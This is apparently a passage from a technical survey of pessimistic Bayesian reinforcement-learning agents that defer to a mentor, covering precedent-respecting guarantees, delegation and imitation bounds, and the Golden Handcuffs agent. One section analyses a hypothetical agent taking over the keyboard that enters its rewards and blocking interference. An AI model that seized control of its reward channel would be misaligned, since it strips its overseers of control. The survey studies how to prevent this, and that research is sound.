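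so the agent never makes the trial. If the untried action in fact pays 1, the agent gives up half the possible reward forever. At γ = 0.99 the same trial is worth just over 0.5, so a more patient agent would make it. Sunehag and Hutter note that Bayesian agents can miss optimality in this way even when the list of models is finite and every model has a positive prior probability.

Cohen and colleagues give an example in which the agent explores at first and then stops. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent's prior probability that this step never comes is 1/2. At the start, a single trial of the second action raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. But if a trial at step 100 fails, the probability that the better reward will never come rises to 102/103. Another trial is then worth at most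 0.455, so the agent never tries again, even if the better reward becomes available at step 150.

Stopping is the right decision by the agent's own probabilities. It is too early only by the standard of asymptotic optimality, and Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable given the dangers of meeting that standard. They propose leaving exploration to a mentor.

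## The pessimistic Bayesian agent and its mentor: what has been proved

A mentor lets a pessimistic agent learn about actions it would never try by itself. Cohen and Hutter built an idealised agent around this idea. They wanted to know what pessimism can guarantee in a world with traps, so they gave the agent unlimited computing power and assumed very little about its environment.

In a simple environment, a designer could use a simpler rule that lets the agent take an action in a state only if the mentor has already taken it there. This rule fails in a complicated environment, where the same state rarely recurs, and in a changing one, where an action that was safe for the mentor last year may not be safe now. Cohen and Hutter therefore use world models that predict the next observation and reward from the whole history h_t of actions, observations and rewards. They don't assume that the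 agent can undo its mistakes.

### The set of models that counts

The agent starts with a countable class of world models, which may be infinite but can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each model ν has a prior probability w(ν) above zero. After every step, the agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model assigned to what just happened, then rescales the weights to sum to 1, which gives the posterior w(ν|h_t). Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and multiplying values by 1−γ puts them on the same scale.

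The agent then chooses a plan as follows:

1. It ranks the models by posterior weight, from heaviest to lightest.
2. It takes models from the top of the ranking until their total weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets.
3. It uses this top set as its set of plausible models and picks the policy π^β with the best worst case over it.

The value of this best worst case is the agent's pessimistic value. Suppose the class has four models and the agent must choose between two plans.

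| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior weight | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Value of the risky plan | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Value of the safe plan | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.4 |

With β = 0.8, models 1 and 2 are enough, because together they hold 0.85 of the posterior. The worst case is 0.8 for the risky plan and 0.5 for the safe one, so the agent picks the risky plan. With β = 0.9, the agent has to add model 3. The worst case becomes 0.1 for the risky plan and 0.45 for the safe one, so the agent picks the safe plan. An agent that averaged over the posterior would value the risky plan at 0.75 and the safe one at 0.49, and would pick the risky plan.

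New evidence can change the agent's choice even if β stays the same. Suppose the next observation has probability 0.8 under models 1 and 2, and 0.2 under models 3 and 4. Models 1 and 2 then have 0.96 of the posterior probability, and the agent with β = 0.9 switches to the risky plan. This happens only if the models make different predictions about something the agent observes. If two models differ only in their predictions about an action that nobody takes, their relative weights never change.

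### When the agent asks

The agent also keeps a posterior over policies that the mentor might be following, and updates it only at steps where the mentor acts. To decide whether to ask, it draws one world model and one mentor policy at random from the two posteriors. It calculates the value X of following that policy in that world and compares this with its own pessimistic value Y. The mentor chooses the action if

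X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0,

where Z is a fresh positive random number, for instance one drawn uniformly between 0 and 2.

In the example, suppose the agent is sure the mentor would follow the risky plan. With β = 0.9, Y is 0.45. The agent draws model 1 with probability 0.60, in which case the mentor's value exceeds Y by 0.45, and Z is smaller than this difference with probability 0.225. It draws model 2 with probability 0.25, in which case the difference is 0.35, and Z is smaller with probability 0.175. Models 3 and 4 never lead to a request. The agent therefore asks with probability 0.60 × 0.225 + 0.25 × 0.175, or about 18 percent. With β = 0.8, Y rises to 0.8 and the probability of asking falls to 3 percent. A more pessimistic agent asks more often because a higher β lowers its estimate of its own plans but not its estimate of the mentor.

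Y = 0 when, for every plan, some model in the top set predicts no reward. Cohen and Hutter require the true rewards to stay above some small positive number, and they prove that Y = 0 then occurs only finitely often. According to their announcement of the agent, if the designers broke this requirement, the performance results would fail but the safety results would still hold.

The mentor can be a person or a policy already known to be safe, and it only needs to act well. In many other schemes, a person watches the agent and intervenes. Cohen and Hutter point out that this person may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves.

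### Catching up with the mentor

From here on, μ stands for the true world model and π^m for the mentor's policy. Cohen and Hutter assume that μ is in the agent's class of world models and that π^m is in its class of mentor policies. They then prove that, with probability 1,

lim inf ( V_μ^{π^β}(h_t) − V_μ^{π^m}(h_t) ) ≥ 0.

In the long run, then, the agent's own plan is worth at least as much as the mentor's, for any β below 1.

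If a model's predictions of what the agent observes keep differing from the truth, its posterior weight goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter start their proof with a lemma showing that all the models in the top set eventually agree with the truth about the consequences of the agent's actual behaviour, including the steps it hands to the mentor. The lemma doesn't complete the proof, because an agent that rarely asked for help might go on undervaluing what the mentor does.

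The rule for asking prevents this. Suppose that the mentor's policy were better by more than 0.07 at infinitely many steps. The posterior weights of the true world model and the true mentor model do not tend to zero, so the agent keeps drawing the true pair with at least some fixed probability. When it draws that pair and Z is small, it asks the mentor. Runs of k mentor actions therefore keep occurring, for every k, and the models in the top set come to agree about the outcomes of such runs.

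The agent's plan has the best worst case of all plans, including copying the mentor for k steps and then returning to its own policy. Any remaining advantage for the mentor would have to come from rewards more than k steps away, which discounting shrinks by a factor of γ^k. With γ = 0.99, an advantage of 0.07 becomes impossible once the runs reach 349 steps, which contradicts the assumption that the mentor has this advantage.

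Cohen and Hutter use this result to prove that the probability of asking goes to zero. Once the mentor has no advantage under any pair of models that keeps its weight, the positive number Z almost always prevents a request. The total number of requests may still be infinite. For example, an agent that asked with probability 1/t at step t would ask about 14 times on average in the first million steps, but would never stop for good. Rohin Shah, commenting on Cohen and Hutter's announcement, wrote that the agent queries the mentor finitely many times, which is more than the paper proves.

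Like asymptotic optimality, this result compares policies only from the agent's current position, so it still holds after the agent has fallen into a trap. Proving that the agent avoids traps requires a separate theorem.

### Respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter define an event as any set of histories that end with an action. The event happens when the history, including the latest action, belongs to that set. For example, an event could be someone giving a patient five times the usual dose. Their main safety result, the Probably Respecting Precedent Theorem, states that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never make a given event E happen unless the mentor has already done so.

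The proof uses a made-up world model, μ_E, that behaves exactly like the true world model, μ, until E happens and gives a reward of 0 from then on. A program that can simulate μ and check for E at every step can also simulate μ_E. Cohen and Hutter therefore let the agent's class contain every world model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory. If a program can check for E quickly enough, μ_E is also in the class and has a positive prior. Let c_E be the ratio w(μ_E)/w(μ). The argument then takes four steps.

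1. Until E happens, μ and μ_E give the same probability to everything the agent observes. Their weights rise and fall together, so w(μ_E|h_t) = c_E · w(μ|h_t).
2. The models outside the top set have a total weight of less than 1−β. If w(μ_E|h_t) is greater than 1−β, then μ_E must be in the top set.
3. With μ_E in the top set, any plan that triggers E with its next action has a worst-case value of 0. If some other plan has a positive worst case, the agent prefers that plan. If none does, then Y = 0 and the mentor takes the step.
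4. Misleading observations could still push the weight of the truth so low that μ_E drops out of the top set. The probability that the truth's weight ever falls to 1/c of its prior value is at most 1/c.

Step 4 uses Doob's martingale inequality, which can be understood in terms of betting. The quantity 1/w(μ|h_t) behaves like a player's money in a fair game, because its expected value after the next step equals its present value. If it grew by a factor of c with probability greater than 1/c, the player could expect a profit by stopping whenever that happened, which is impossible in a fair game.

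By steps 1 and 2, μ_E stays in the top set as long as the weight of the truth stays above (1−β)/c_E. Setting c = c_E · w(μ)/(1−β) in step 4 gives

P(the agent is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1−β) / (c_E · w(μ)).

The bound covers the agent's entire lifetime. The designers need only a limit on how hard the bad event is to detect and a lower bound on c_E, so they don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

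### How pessimistic the agent must be

Suppose that the truth has a prior weight of 0.01, that c_E is 0.001, and that the designers accept a failure probability of 1 percent. Then

1 − β = 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷.

The top set must hold more than 99.99999 percent of the posterior. At β = 0.99 the formula gives −999, which guarantees nothing.

This level of pessimism protects against many events at once. The guarantee can fail only if the agent's weight on the true model falls too far, and this condition is the same for every event. The 1 percent risk of failure therefore covers all events with c_E of at least 0.001 together, so the designers don't have to add up separate risks.

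More complicated events require much more pessimism. If the prior halves with each extra bit in a model's program, a c_E of 0.001 corresponds to an event E that takes about ten bits to describe. For an event that takes 100 bits, c_E is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and 1−β has to be about 8 × 10⁻³⁵.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the factor w(μ) is less of a problem than it looks. The mentor could take the first N steps, and the agent could then use its posterior as a new prior. If this raised the weight of the truth from 0.01 to 0.5, 1−β could rise to 5 × 10⁻⁶. However, these steps can't raise c_E, because no observation distinguishes μ_E from μ until E happens. Even if the agent became almost certain of the truth, 1−β would still have to be about 10⁻⁵ or less.

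### What counts as unprecedented

The theorem concerns the action that completes an event, but many harms take time to appear. Cohen and Hutter deal with this in their announcement by treating "everyone is probably about to be dead" as an event, which happens as soon as someone takes the fatal action. But a program has to predict the future to detect such an event, and that may take more time than the limits on the model class allow.

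The protection ends once there is a precedent. Suppose the mentor gives one patient a fivefold dose and the rewards continue. This refutes the model in which a fivefold dose ends all reward, and the theorem no longer protects against such doses. A fivefold dose for a patient with kidney failure would be a separate event and still unprecedented, but specifying it takes a longer description, so protection against it requires a higher β.

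The theorem also applies to harmless events. Reaching step one million is an event, and every possible action at that step completes it. If its c_E is large enough, the mentor will probably have to act at that step, for no practical reason. A new and better treatment is also unprecedented, so the theorem blocks it just as it blocks a disaster.

Cohen and Hutter derive two further results from the theorem. First, the agent has no reason to bring about E for the sake of later reward, because in the worst case there is no reward after E. Second, if a program can quickly determine which actions the mentor would never take, the probability that the agent ever takes one of them goes to zero as β approaches 1. This guarantee does not cover an action that the mentor takes by mistake one time in a million, and the agent might take that action much more often.

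An imitation learner can have a guarantee about such rare actions. Cohen's doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023), develops one alongside the reward-seeking agent. If an event is unlikely when the demonstrator acts, the thesis gives an upper limit on its probability when the imitator acts instead. According to the post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the imitator underestimates the probability of each action and uses the remaining probability to ask for help. Suppose two plausible models of the demonstrator both assign probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to two actions, and a third assigns 0.5 to each. The imitator takes the lowest figure for each action, 0.5 and 0.3, and asks the demonstrator for help with probability 0.2.

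### A mentor who tosses a coin

Cohen and Hutter ask whether a very pessimistic agent would become a copy of its mentor, and they use an example to show that it need not. The mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives a reward of 1/2. They prove that the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever the value of β.

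The mentor's policy is worth 3/4 on average. The agent's own policy must eventually be worth at least as much from every step onward, including steps at which it chooses tails. If it alternated between tails and heads, its value before each tails would be

1/2 + (1/2) · γ/(1+γ),

which is 0.737 for γ = 0.9. This is slightly less than 3/4, so heads must outnumber tails soon after every tails. For γ = 0.9, the proof guarantees only about 51 percent heads. The agent would choose heads every time if all the models in its top set agreed that heads will always pay more.

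The example also shows a limit of the precedent theorem. Let E be the event that an observer counting the choices becomes 99 percent sure that they favour heads. If the mentor made every choice, E would probably never happen. With the agent in charge, E is certain to happen eventually. Yet E is easy to detect, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to cause it. Both results can hold only if the mentor usually makes the choice that triggers E. The agent builds up a surplus of heads, and then the mentor's coin lands on heads at one of the agent's requests.

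A mentor who would be very unlikely to cause an event when acting alone may therefore cause it from a situation that the agent has created. If the event were a real disaster, designers would have to trust the mentor in those situations too. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) acknowledge the same difficulty in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* for a later agent, whose mentors inherit the consequences of other policies' actions.

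### Whether a safe agent would be useful

The most serious doubt about the agent is Cohen's own statement, in his announcement with Hutter, that he does not know how useful it would be at a level of pessimism we could be confident is safe. He writes that it would need more observations before it started to act, and that it might never do much better than a human. Shah takes this to mean that such an agent may always defer to the mentor. He also doubts that any method that ignores what people value can rule out all catastrophes and still be useful enough to replace other AI techniques.

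Taken literally, "always" conflicts with the proof that the probability of asking goes to zero for any fixed β below 1. But the proof doesn't bound how long this takes, so an agent could keep deferring for longer than anyone would run it.

How soon the agent can act depends on which models keep it from acting. If a model gives each observation half the probability that the truth does, its weight relative to the truth falls by a factor of ten million in 24 steps, so evidence removes it quickly even at β = 1 − 10⁻⁷. Models like μ_E predict everything correctly until their event happens, so evidence can't remove them before then. The agent can therefore eventually act freely where the mentor's behaviour has tested its models, but it must still avoid causing simple events that have never happened.

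Cohen and Hutter argue informally that the agent would still outperform many human mentors. They suggest, hesitantly, that people "very often" fail to exploit patterns that are 99 percent likely to be real given what they have seen, and they expect a 99 percent pessimistic agent to exploit such patterns. But the safety guarantee in the worked example requires β = 0.9999999. At that level, a pattern would have to be almost ten million times as likely to be real as to be a coincidence, and far fewer patterns meet that standard.

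Cohen gives a similar reason for optimism in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He expects the agent to generalise widely and confidently enough from the results of ordinary human actions to outperform humans. He adds that he would prefer people to stick with imitation learning and use none of his reward-seeking designs.

### The truth must be in the class

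If the class doesn't contain the truth, w(μ) is zero and the bound is meaningless. Cohen and Hutter consider the assumption that it does innocuous for a class as large as all semicomputable world models, roughly those whose probabilities a program can approximate ever more closely from below. The precedent theorem uses a class with limits on time and memory, so the real world must also fit within those limits. A practical agent would need a much smaller class, for which the assumption is harder to defend.

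The agent's computer is part of the world, so one may ask whether the agent can contain a model of a world that includes itself. The post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* answers this for the imitation learner, and the answer seems to apply to this agent as well. As long as the computer keeps working, a model of the world outside it makes the same predictions as a model of the whole world, so either can count as the true model.

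Even if the truth is in the class, its prior weight may be extremely small. In the comments on that post, Paul Christiano estimated that the correct model of a human demonstrator probably has a prior weight below 2^(−10¹⁴). If w(μ) were that small, the β in the precedent theorem would be indistinguishable from 1 in practice.

Cohen replied that ordinary observations would quickly eliminate most of the wrong models. The important quantity is then the ratio of the true model's weight to the weight of models that behave well until they can do harm. This is a stronger version of the argument for starting with mentor-led steps, but no one in the discussion could say how large the ratio is. Christiano thought there was a significant probability that the harmful models outweigh the true one by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

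### Tampering with the reward

Cohen and Hutter also hope that pessimism will stop an agent from seizing control of its reward. In their example, an operator in Oxford enters the agent's rewards on a keyboard, and two world models fit all the data. The reward depends on how satisfied the operators are in one model, and on which keys someone presses in the other. Under the keyboard model, the best plan is to take over the keyboard and prevent anyone from interfering.

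Suppose the satisfaction model has weight 0.3 and the keyboard model 0.7. A takeover is worth 0 under the first and 1 under the second, while honest work is worth 0.6 under both. An agent that averages over the two models values the takeover at 0.7 and carries it out. It might also try a takeover to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent with β of at least 0.7 has both models in its top set. The takeover then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does honest work.

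The argument works only if the satisfaction model is in the top set. During honest work, both models predict the same rewards, so their relative weights never change. If the keyboard model starts out a million times as likely, an agent with β = 0.99 will never take the satisfaction model into account.

In Cohen and Hutter's announcement, Cohen suggests that a much lower β would be enough here than the precedent theorem requires to guard against human extinction. The paper does not prove this. Cohen and Hutter write that one should take the worrying half of the argument more seriously than the reassuring half. Only the precedent theorem gives a formal guarantee. The takeover is an unprecedented event if the mentor has never done it, but the theorem also requires that a program can recognise it from the history and that β is very close to 1.

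### Computing the agent's choices

The agent is a mathematical definition, and no one could run it with a large class of models. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates it, but the algorithm considers every possible history up to a planning horizon. For γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.1, the horizon is 22 steps. With only two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are 8²² possible histories, or about 7 × 10¹⁹, and the algorithm has to evaluate them under every model in the top set.

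The algorithm also differs slightly from the definition, because it picks the worst model again at each planning step instead of using a single worst model for the whole future. This is the rectangular kind of worst case, as in the example of the allergic patient and the two drugs, and it can make the agent more pessimistic than the definition requires.

Cohen's thesis addresses part of the computing problem. Gaussian processes provide good estimates of uncertainty, but the basic method requires computation that grows with the cube of the number of data points. Cohen developed a version in which computation grows only slightly faster than the number of points. For a million points, ignoring constants, it needs about 2 × 10⁷ operations instead of about 10¹⁸. On regression benchmarks, it clearly outperformed a standard family of fast approximations.

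Another approach replaces the minimum over models with a search. In Cohen and Hutter's announcement, Cohen imagines an adversary that looks for a simple world model that fits the past but makes the agent's plan look bad. In the interview with Hear This Idea, he points to RAMBO, an offline method that other researchers developed independently. RAMBO trains one neural network to maximise reward and another, the world model, to minimise it while still fitting the data. Cohen thinks a much larger version could plausibly become a safe, superhuman learner. The precedent theorem would not apply directly to that version, because the theorem's proof requires the adversary to find μ_E whenever that model has enough weight, and a trained network might fail to find it.

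### No deadline

Every performance result for the agent concerns the limit as time goes to infinity. Cohen and Hutter explain that traps make regret bounds impossible in general environments. Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons, one of which ends all rewards, and has no evidence about which one. No way of choosing is safe in both possible worlds.

A mentor who knows which button is safe removes this obstacle, so an agent with a mentor could in principle have a bound that holds at every finite time. The 2020 paper doesn't provide one, but Ebtekar and Cohen prove such a bound for a simpler agent, along with a tighter safety guarantee that doesn't depend on the environment's complexity.

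## Proofs with rates: how often an agent must ask for help

An agent can grow safer at every step and still be almost certain to destroy itself. Suppose that its chance of a fatal mistake is 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third and so on. The risk goes to zero, but the chance of surviving T steps is

(1/2) · (2/3) · (3/4) · … · (T/(T+1)) = 1/(T+1),

or one in a thousand after 999 steps. A guarantee about the limit alone can't exclude such an agent. Before deploying one, designers would want a bound on its losses over a stated number of steps, and another on how often it will call on its mentor.

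How a bound counts losses also matters. Many bounds, like asymptotic optimality, exclude losses from any trap the agent has already entered. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) instead compares the agent with a mentor that runs separately from the same starting state. In the paper's "Heaven or Hell" example, one action leads to a high reward forever and the other to a low one. If those rewards are 1 and 0, and the mentor reaches Heaven while the agent reaches Hell, the agent's regret over T steps is T − 1.

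Under the stricter measure, any fixed risk of falling into a trap is too high. A 1 percent chance of an early trap lowers expected reward by about 10,000 units over a million steps and by 10 million over a billion. Regret is sublinear if the average loss per step goes to zero as the run gets longer, so the risk of a trap must shrink as the planned length of the run grows.

### An advisor who is sometimes right

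In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proved a bound of the stricter kind for an agent that can delegate single actions to an advisor. The environment has finitely many states and actions. The agent knows the reward of each state and has a list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis specifies how the environment and the advisor behave.

The advisor must never take an action that reduces the value attainable in the long run, and in every state they must take a long-run optimal action with probability greater than some ε. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* explains that an earlier result needed a much better advisor, whose most likely action was always the optimal one.

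The agent works in intervals, as follows:

1. At the start of each interval, it draws one hypothesis from its posterior and adopts the best policy for that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action in this state. If so, it delegates.
3. After each step, it updates the posterior, using the advisor's choices as evidence, and drops every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

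Suppose two equally probable hypotheses remain, and the agent wants to give a patient a high dose. Under the first hypothesis, the advisor gives such patients this dose one time in ten, and under the second, never. The agent therefore delegates. If the advisor gives the dose, the agent learns that it is safe. If the advisor chooses something else, the first hypothesis loses a tenth of its weight relative to the second. With η = 0.01, the agent drops the first hypothesis after 44 delegations in a row in which the advisor doesn't give the dose.

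Kosoy shows that each delegation yields, on average, information of at least order ηε. The agent's initial uncertainty over the N hypotheses is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε). Lowering the threshold η therefore allows more delegations, while raising it makes the agent more likely to drop the true hypothesis, after which it could enter a trap. The probability of dropping the true hypothesis is at most η(N−1).

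To balance the two, Kosoy lowers η as γ approaches 1. Let T = 1/(1−γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter at that discount. Regret then grows as T^(3/4) and the number of delegations as T^(1/4). If we ignore all constants, T = 100 million gives 100 delegations and a loss of 1 percent of the possible reward. But the constants are large. With ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and recoverable mistakes that lose about one unit of reward, they raise the figures to about 38,000 delegations and a loss of 86 percent, before including a further constant that Kosoy leaves unspecified.

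The agent can perform far better than its advisor. In a bandit where every arm is safe, an advisor who picks arms at random meets both conditions, and the agent's regret against the best arm is still sublinear. The theorem requires a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one. The agent must also know its discount factor in advance, because η and the length of the intervals depend on it.

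### Copying a person in a world that never resets

An imitator needs a model only of the demonstrator it copies, not of the environment. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies an imitator in an environment that can be of any kind and never resets. The demonstrator may follow any policy, including a random one, as long as the policy belongs to a countable class that the imitator knows. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it. The remaining probability is the chance that the imitator asks for help.

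A model counts as plausible if its posterior weight is at least α times the combined posterior weight of all models that are at least as probable, itself included. If the true model of the demonstrator has prior weight w, it stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. Setting α to a hundredth of w makes this probability at least 99 percent.

Let θ_t be the probability of asking at step t, and A the number of actions. The expected sum of θ_t³ over the imitator's whole lifetime is at most

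A · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

The bound involves θ_t³ because the imitator learns only when it asks. In ordinary prediction, where every observation is informative, the proof bounds the sum of squared disagreements between plausible models. At step t, the imitator asks and sees the demonstrator act with probability θ_t, so a disagreement of size θ_t adds θ_t · θ_t² = θ_t³ to the expected total. Because this total is bounded, the number of requests in T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3).

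In a simulation, the demonstrator works at a travel agency and recommends restaurants to three clients. She picks four yes-or-no features at random, with probabilities that suit each client, and a client quits if the recommendations clearly stop fitting. The imitator started with 531,441 models of her habits. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. The theorem's bound is so much looser that, at the simulation's α of 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator could ask at every one of the first 2 × 10⁵⁰ steps without exceeding it.

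Some events would be unlikely if the demonstrator took every action. The main safety theorem limits the probability of any such event when the imitator acts instead, as long as the truth stays in the plausible set. This requires errors to be small throughout the imitator's lifetime, not just in the limit. The theorem also assumes that the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

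The bound is very weak for events that the demonstrator might occasionally cause. Even in a favourable case, with two actions, 1,000 steps, w = 1/2 and α = 0.005, it falls below 1 only if the event's probability under the demonstrator has tens of thousands of zeros after the decimal point. The bound therefore protects against things the demonstrator would never do, but it gives no useful figure for a one-in-a-million accident.

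Cohen and colleagues name two main weaknesses. The class has to contain the true demonstrator, which is often unrealistic, and a designer has to estimate w to set α well. Because α must be below w, the bound on requests grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. They do not know whether a better rate is possible.

### Why rare requests can be fatal

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) wanted guarantees that don't require a Bayesian posterior, which is often too hard to compute. In each of T rounds, their agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. An action's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's. The agent never observes payoffs and learns only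 by asking.

The agent can, however, apply advice to similar inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization, meaning that using the mentor's action for one input on another lowers the payoff by at most c times the distance between the two inputs. Without an assumption like this, a single departure from the mentor's policy could be fatal.

They prove that, even with it, any algorithm that makes a sublinear number of requests has a worst-case regret that tends to 1. So in some problems the mentor is never in danger, but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe unless it keeps asking at a steady rate. This remains true even if the agent knows c and all the inputs in advance.

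The proof uses inputs drawn at random between 0 and 1 and divides this range into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe throughout. The other is safe at the edges and becomes riskier towards the middle, as fast as c allows. Since both actions are safe at every edge, knowing the right action in one section doesn't help an agent find the right action in the next.

Suppose c = 1 and the agent plays a million rounds, asking for help 1,000 times. If there are 10,000 sections, the agent never asks in at least 9,000 of them and can only guess there. It will choose wrongly in about 450,000 rounds, at an average risk of 0.000025 each. The chance of surviving them all is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

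With only 1,000 sections, the agent could ask once in each, but with a million, wrong actions would be so mild that the agent would survive about 88 percent of the time. The proof therefore uses a number of sections that grows faster than the number of requests but more slowly than T. Such a number always exists when requests are sublinear in T.

### Mentors whose habits an agent can learn

This construction needs a mentor whose policy could follow any pattern across the sections. Real mentors may be more regular. Suppose a doctor treats every patient whose test score exceeds some cut-off, and the agent knows this but not the cut-off. The VC dimension of a class of policies is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of actions. The doctor's possible policies have a VC dimension of 1. It is less than 2 because no cut-off leads the doctor to treat the patient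 with the lower of two scores and not the patient with the higher.

Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's regret and its rate of asking for help can both go to zero under two conditions. The agent must know a class with finite VC dimension that contains the mentor's policy, and the inputs must not concentrate too heavily in any small region. If an adversary picks the exact inputs, their theorem instead requires the class to have finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition, since the Littlestone dimension is infinite even for cut-off rules.

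The algorithm combines a standard learning method called Hedge with a test for unfamiliar inputs. Hedge gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. In every round, the agent asks the mentor with a small probability, so that it keeps learning. Otherwise, it draws a policy according to the weights and follows it if the mentor has already recommended the same action for a nearby input. If not, it asks the mentor. Hedge keeps the number of mistakes low, and the test for unfamiliar inputs limits the harm from each one.

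If n numbers describe each input, regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and requests grow as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. Over a million rounds, this gives an added risk of 1 percent and 100,000 requests for n = 1, and an added risk of 52 percent and about 720,000 requests for n = 10. Regret measures only the difference between the agent's risk and the mentor's, so the agent's total risk also includes any risk the mentor runs.

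### Earning reward when mistakes are permanent

The 2024 agent only has to avoid catastrophe. The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that must also earn reward, in environments with infinitely many states where actions can have permanent effects. It improves the algorithm's rate of asking, but the algorithm needs no further change to earn reward.

The proof splits regret into the loss from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the states the agent visits, and the loss from visiting worse states than the mentor would have reached. Since the agent never sees payoffs, its guarantee against catastrophe holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The proof can therefore use payoffs that measure the agent's chance of drifting away from the mentor's course. Drifting can lose at most the whole reward, so the regret is at most T + 1 times the bound for avoiding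 catastrophe. Over a million steps, a catastrophe bound of 0.03 limits regret to about 30,000 units of reward.

Both regret and requests grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With n = 1, this is about 32,000 for a million steps. With n = 10, the agent would need about 10²² steps before its requests fell to a tenth of the total. Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as "only barely sublinear" when n is large. The exponent reflects the number of requests needed to cover an n-dimensional space, and they suggest that an initial offline dataset could provide much of that coverage.

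The guarantee also requires the agent to know the class of possible mentor policies and to measure perfectly how far each new state is from earlier ones. Plaut and colleagues compare the second requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has yet built. The guarantee is relative only to the mentor's performance, whereas Kosoy's agent can approach the best policy with a mediocre advisor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) replaces the mentor with an option to abstain, but proves that sublinear regret is impossible if every input is far from the familiar ones.

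### The Golden Handcuffs agent

Ebtekar and Cohen return to the broad setting of Cohen and Hutter's 2020 agent. Their agent receives true rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior includes models with rewards as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying something new, hence the name "Golden Handcuffs". It maximises value averaged over its posterior rather than searching for a worst-case model, so its pessimism comes entirely from the low-reward models in its prior.

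Control passes to a mentor in either of two situations:

- The value of the agent's best plan is −1 or less. A mentor then takes the next step.
- A random draw starts a mentor rollout. At step t this happens with probability t^(−1/3), and a randomly chosen mentor acts for the next ln t/(6(1−γ)) steps.

At all other times, the agent follows its own best plan. Suppose that L = 99 and that value is on a scale where a constant reward of r is worth r. If a plan has a 2 percent chance of leading to −99 forever and otherwise gives 1 forever, its value is

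0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−99) = −1.

The agent hands over to a mentor if it has no better plan. If it knows a routine that gives 0.6 without this risk, it follows the routine. At a risk of 1 percent, the risky plan would be worth 0, so the agent would follow it if it had nothing better. In general, the agent hands over at a risk of 2/(L+1), which is 0.2 percent for L = 999. If the worst reward in the prior were 0, a 2 percent chance of it would lower the plan's value only from 1 to 0.98.

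The safety handovers eventually stop. True rewards are never negative, so experience counts against models that predict negative rewards in familiar situations. If w is the prior weight of the true environment, the expected number of safety handovers over the agent's entire lifetime is at most

(L/(1−γ)) · ln(1/w),

or about 4,560 for L = 99, γ = 0.9 and w = 0.01. The random rollouts never stop completely, but they become rarer. At γ = 0.9, they take up at most about 345,000 of the first million steps and 5 percent of the first billion.

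The rollouts are included because a Bayesian agent can stop exploring before it discovers a strategy that a mentor knows. With them, Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent catches up with its best mentor at a definite rate. They square the agent's shortfall in value against that mentor at each step and show that the expected sum of these squares over T steps grows as T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. The agent therefore falls short by more than a fixed amount ε at fewer than about T^(2/3+ε) steps, which is the sense in which its regret is of order T^(2/3+ε). The ordinary sum of shortfalls could be larger, but by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the same theorem limits it to roughly T^(5/6).

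These shortfalls are of the forgiving kind, so protection against traps has to come from the safety result.

### Why a mentor must go first

The safety result covers any event E that a program can recognise from the history. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest such program. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E)+C),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on E or the environment, the agent's own plan never triggers E before a mentor has done so. Cohen and Hutter's precedent theorem allows a small probability of failure, which depends on the prior weight of the true environment. This result has no such exception.

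The proof again uses models altered to turn bad once E happens, this time by giving rewards of −L forever. The agent's prior corresponds to running a random program on a universal computer, and the code that detects E adds about K(E) bits to a program. The altered models together therefore have at least 2^(−K(E)) times the weight of the originals, up to a constant factor, and they keep this relative weight until E happens.

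Once E happens, the posterior therefore gives a probability of at least some q to endless rewards of −L, where q is 2^(−K(E)) times a constant. The best possible value is then

1 − (L+1)q,

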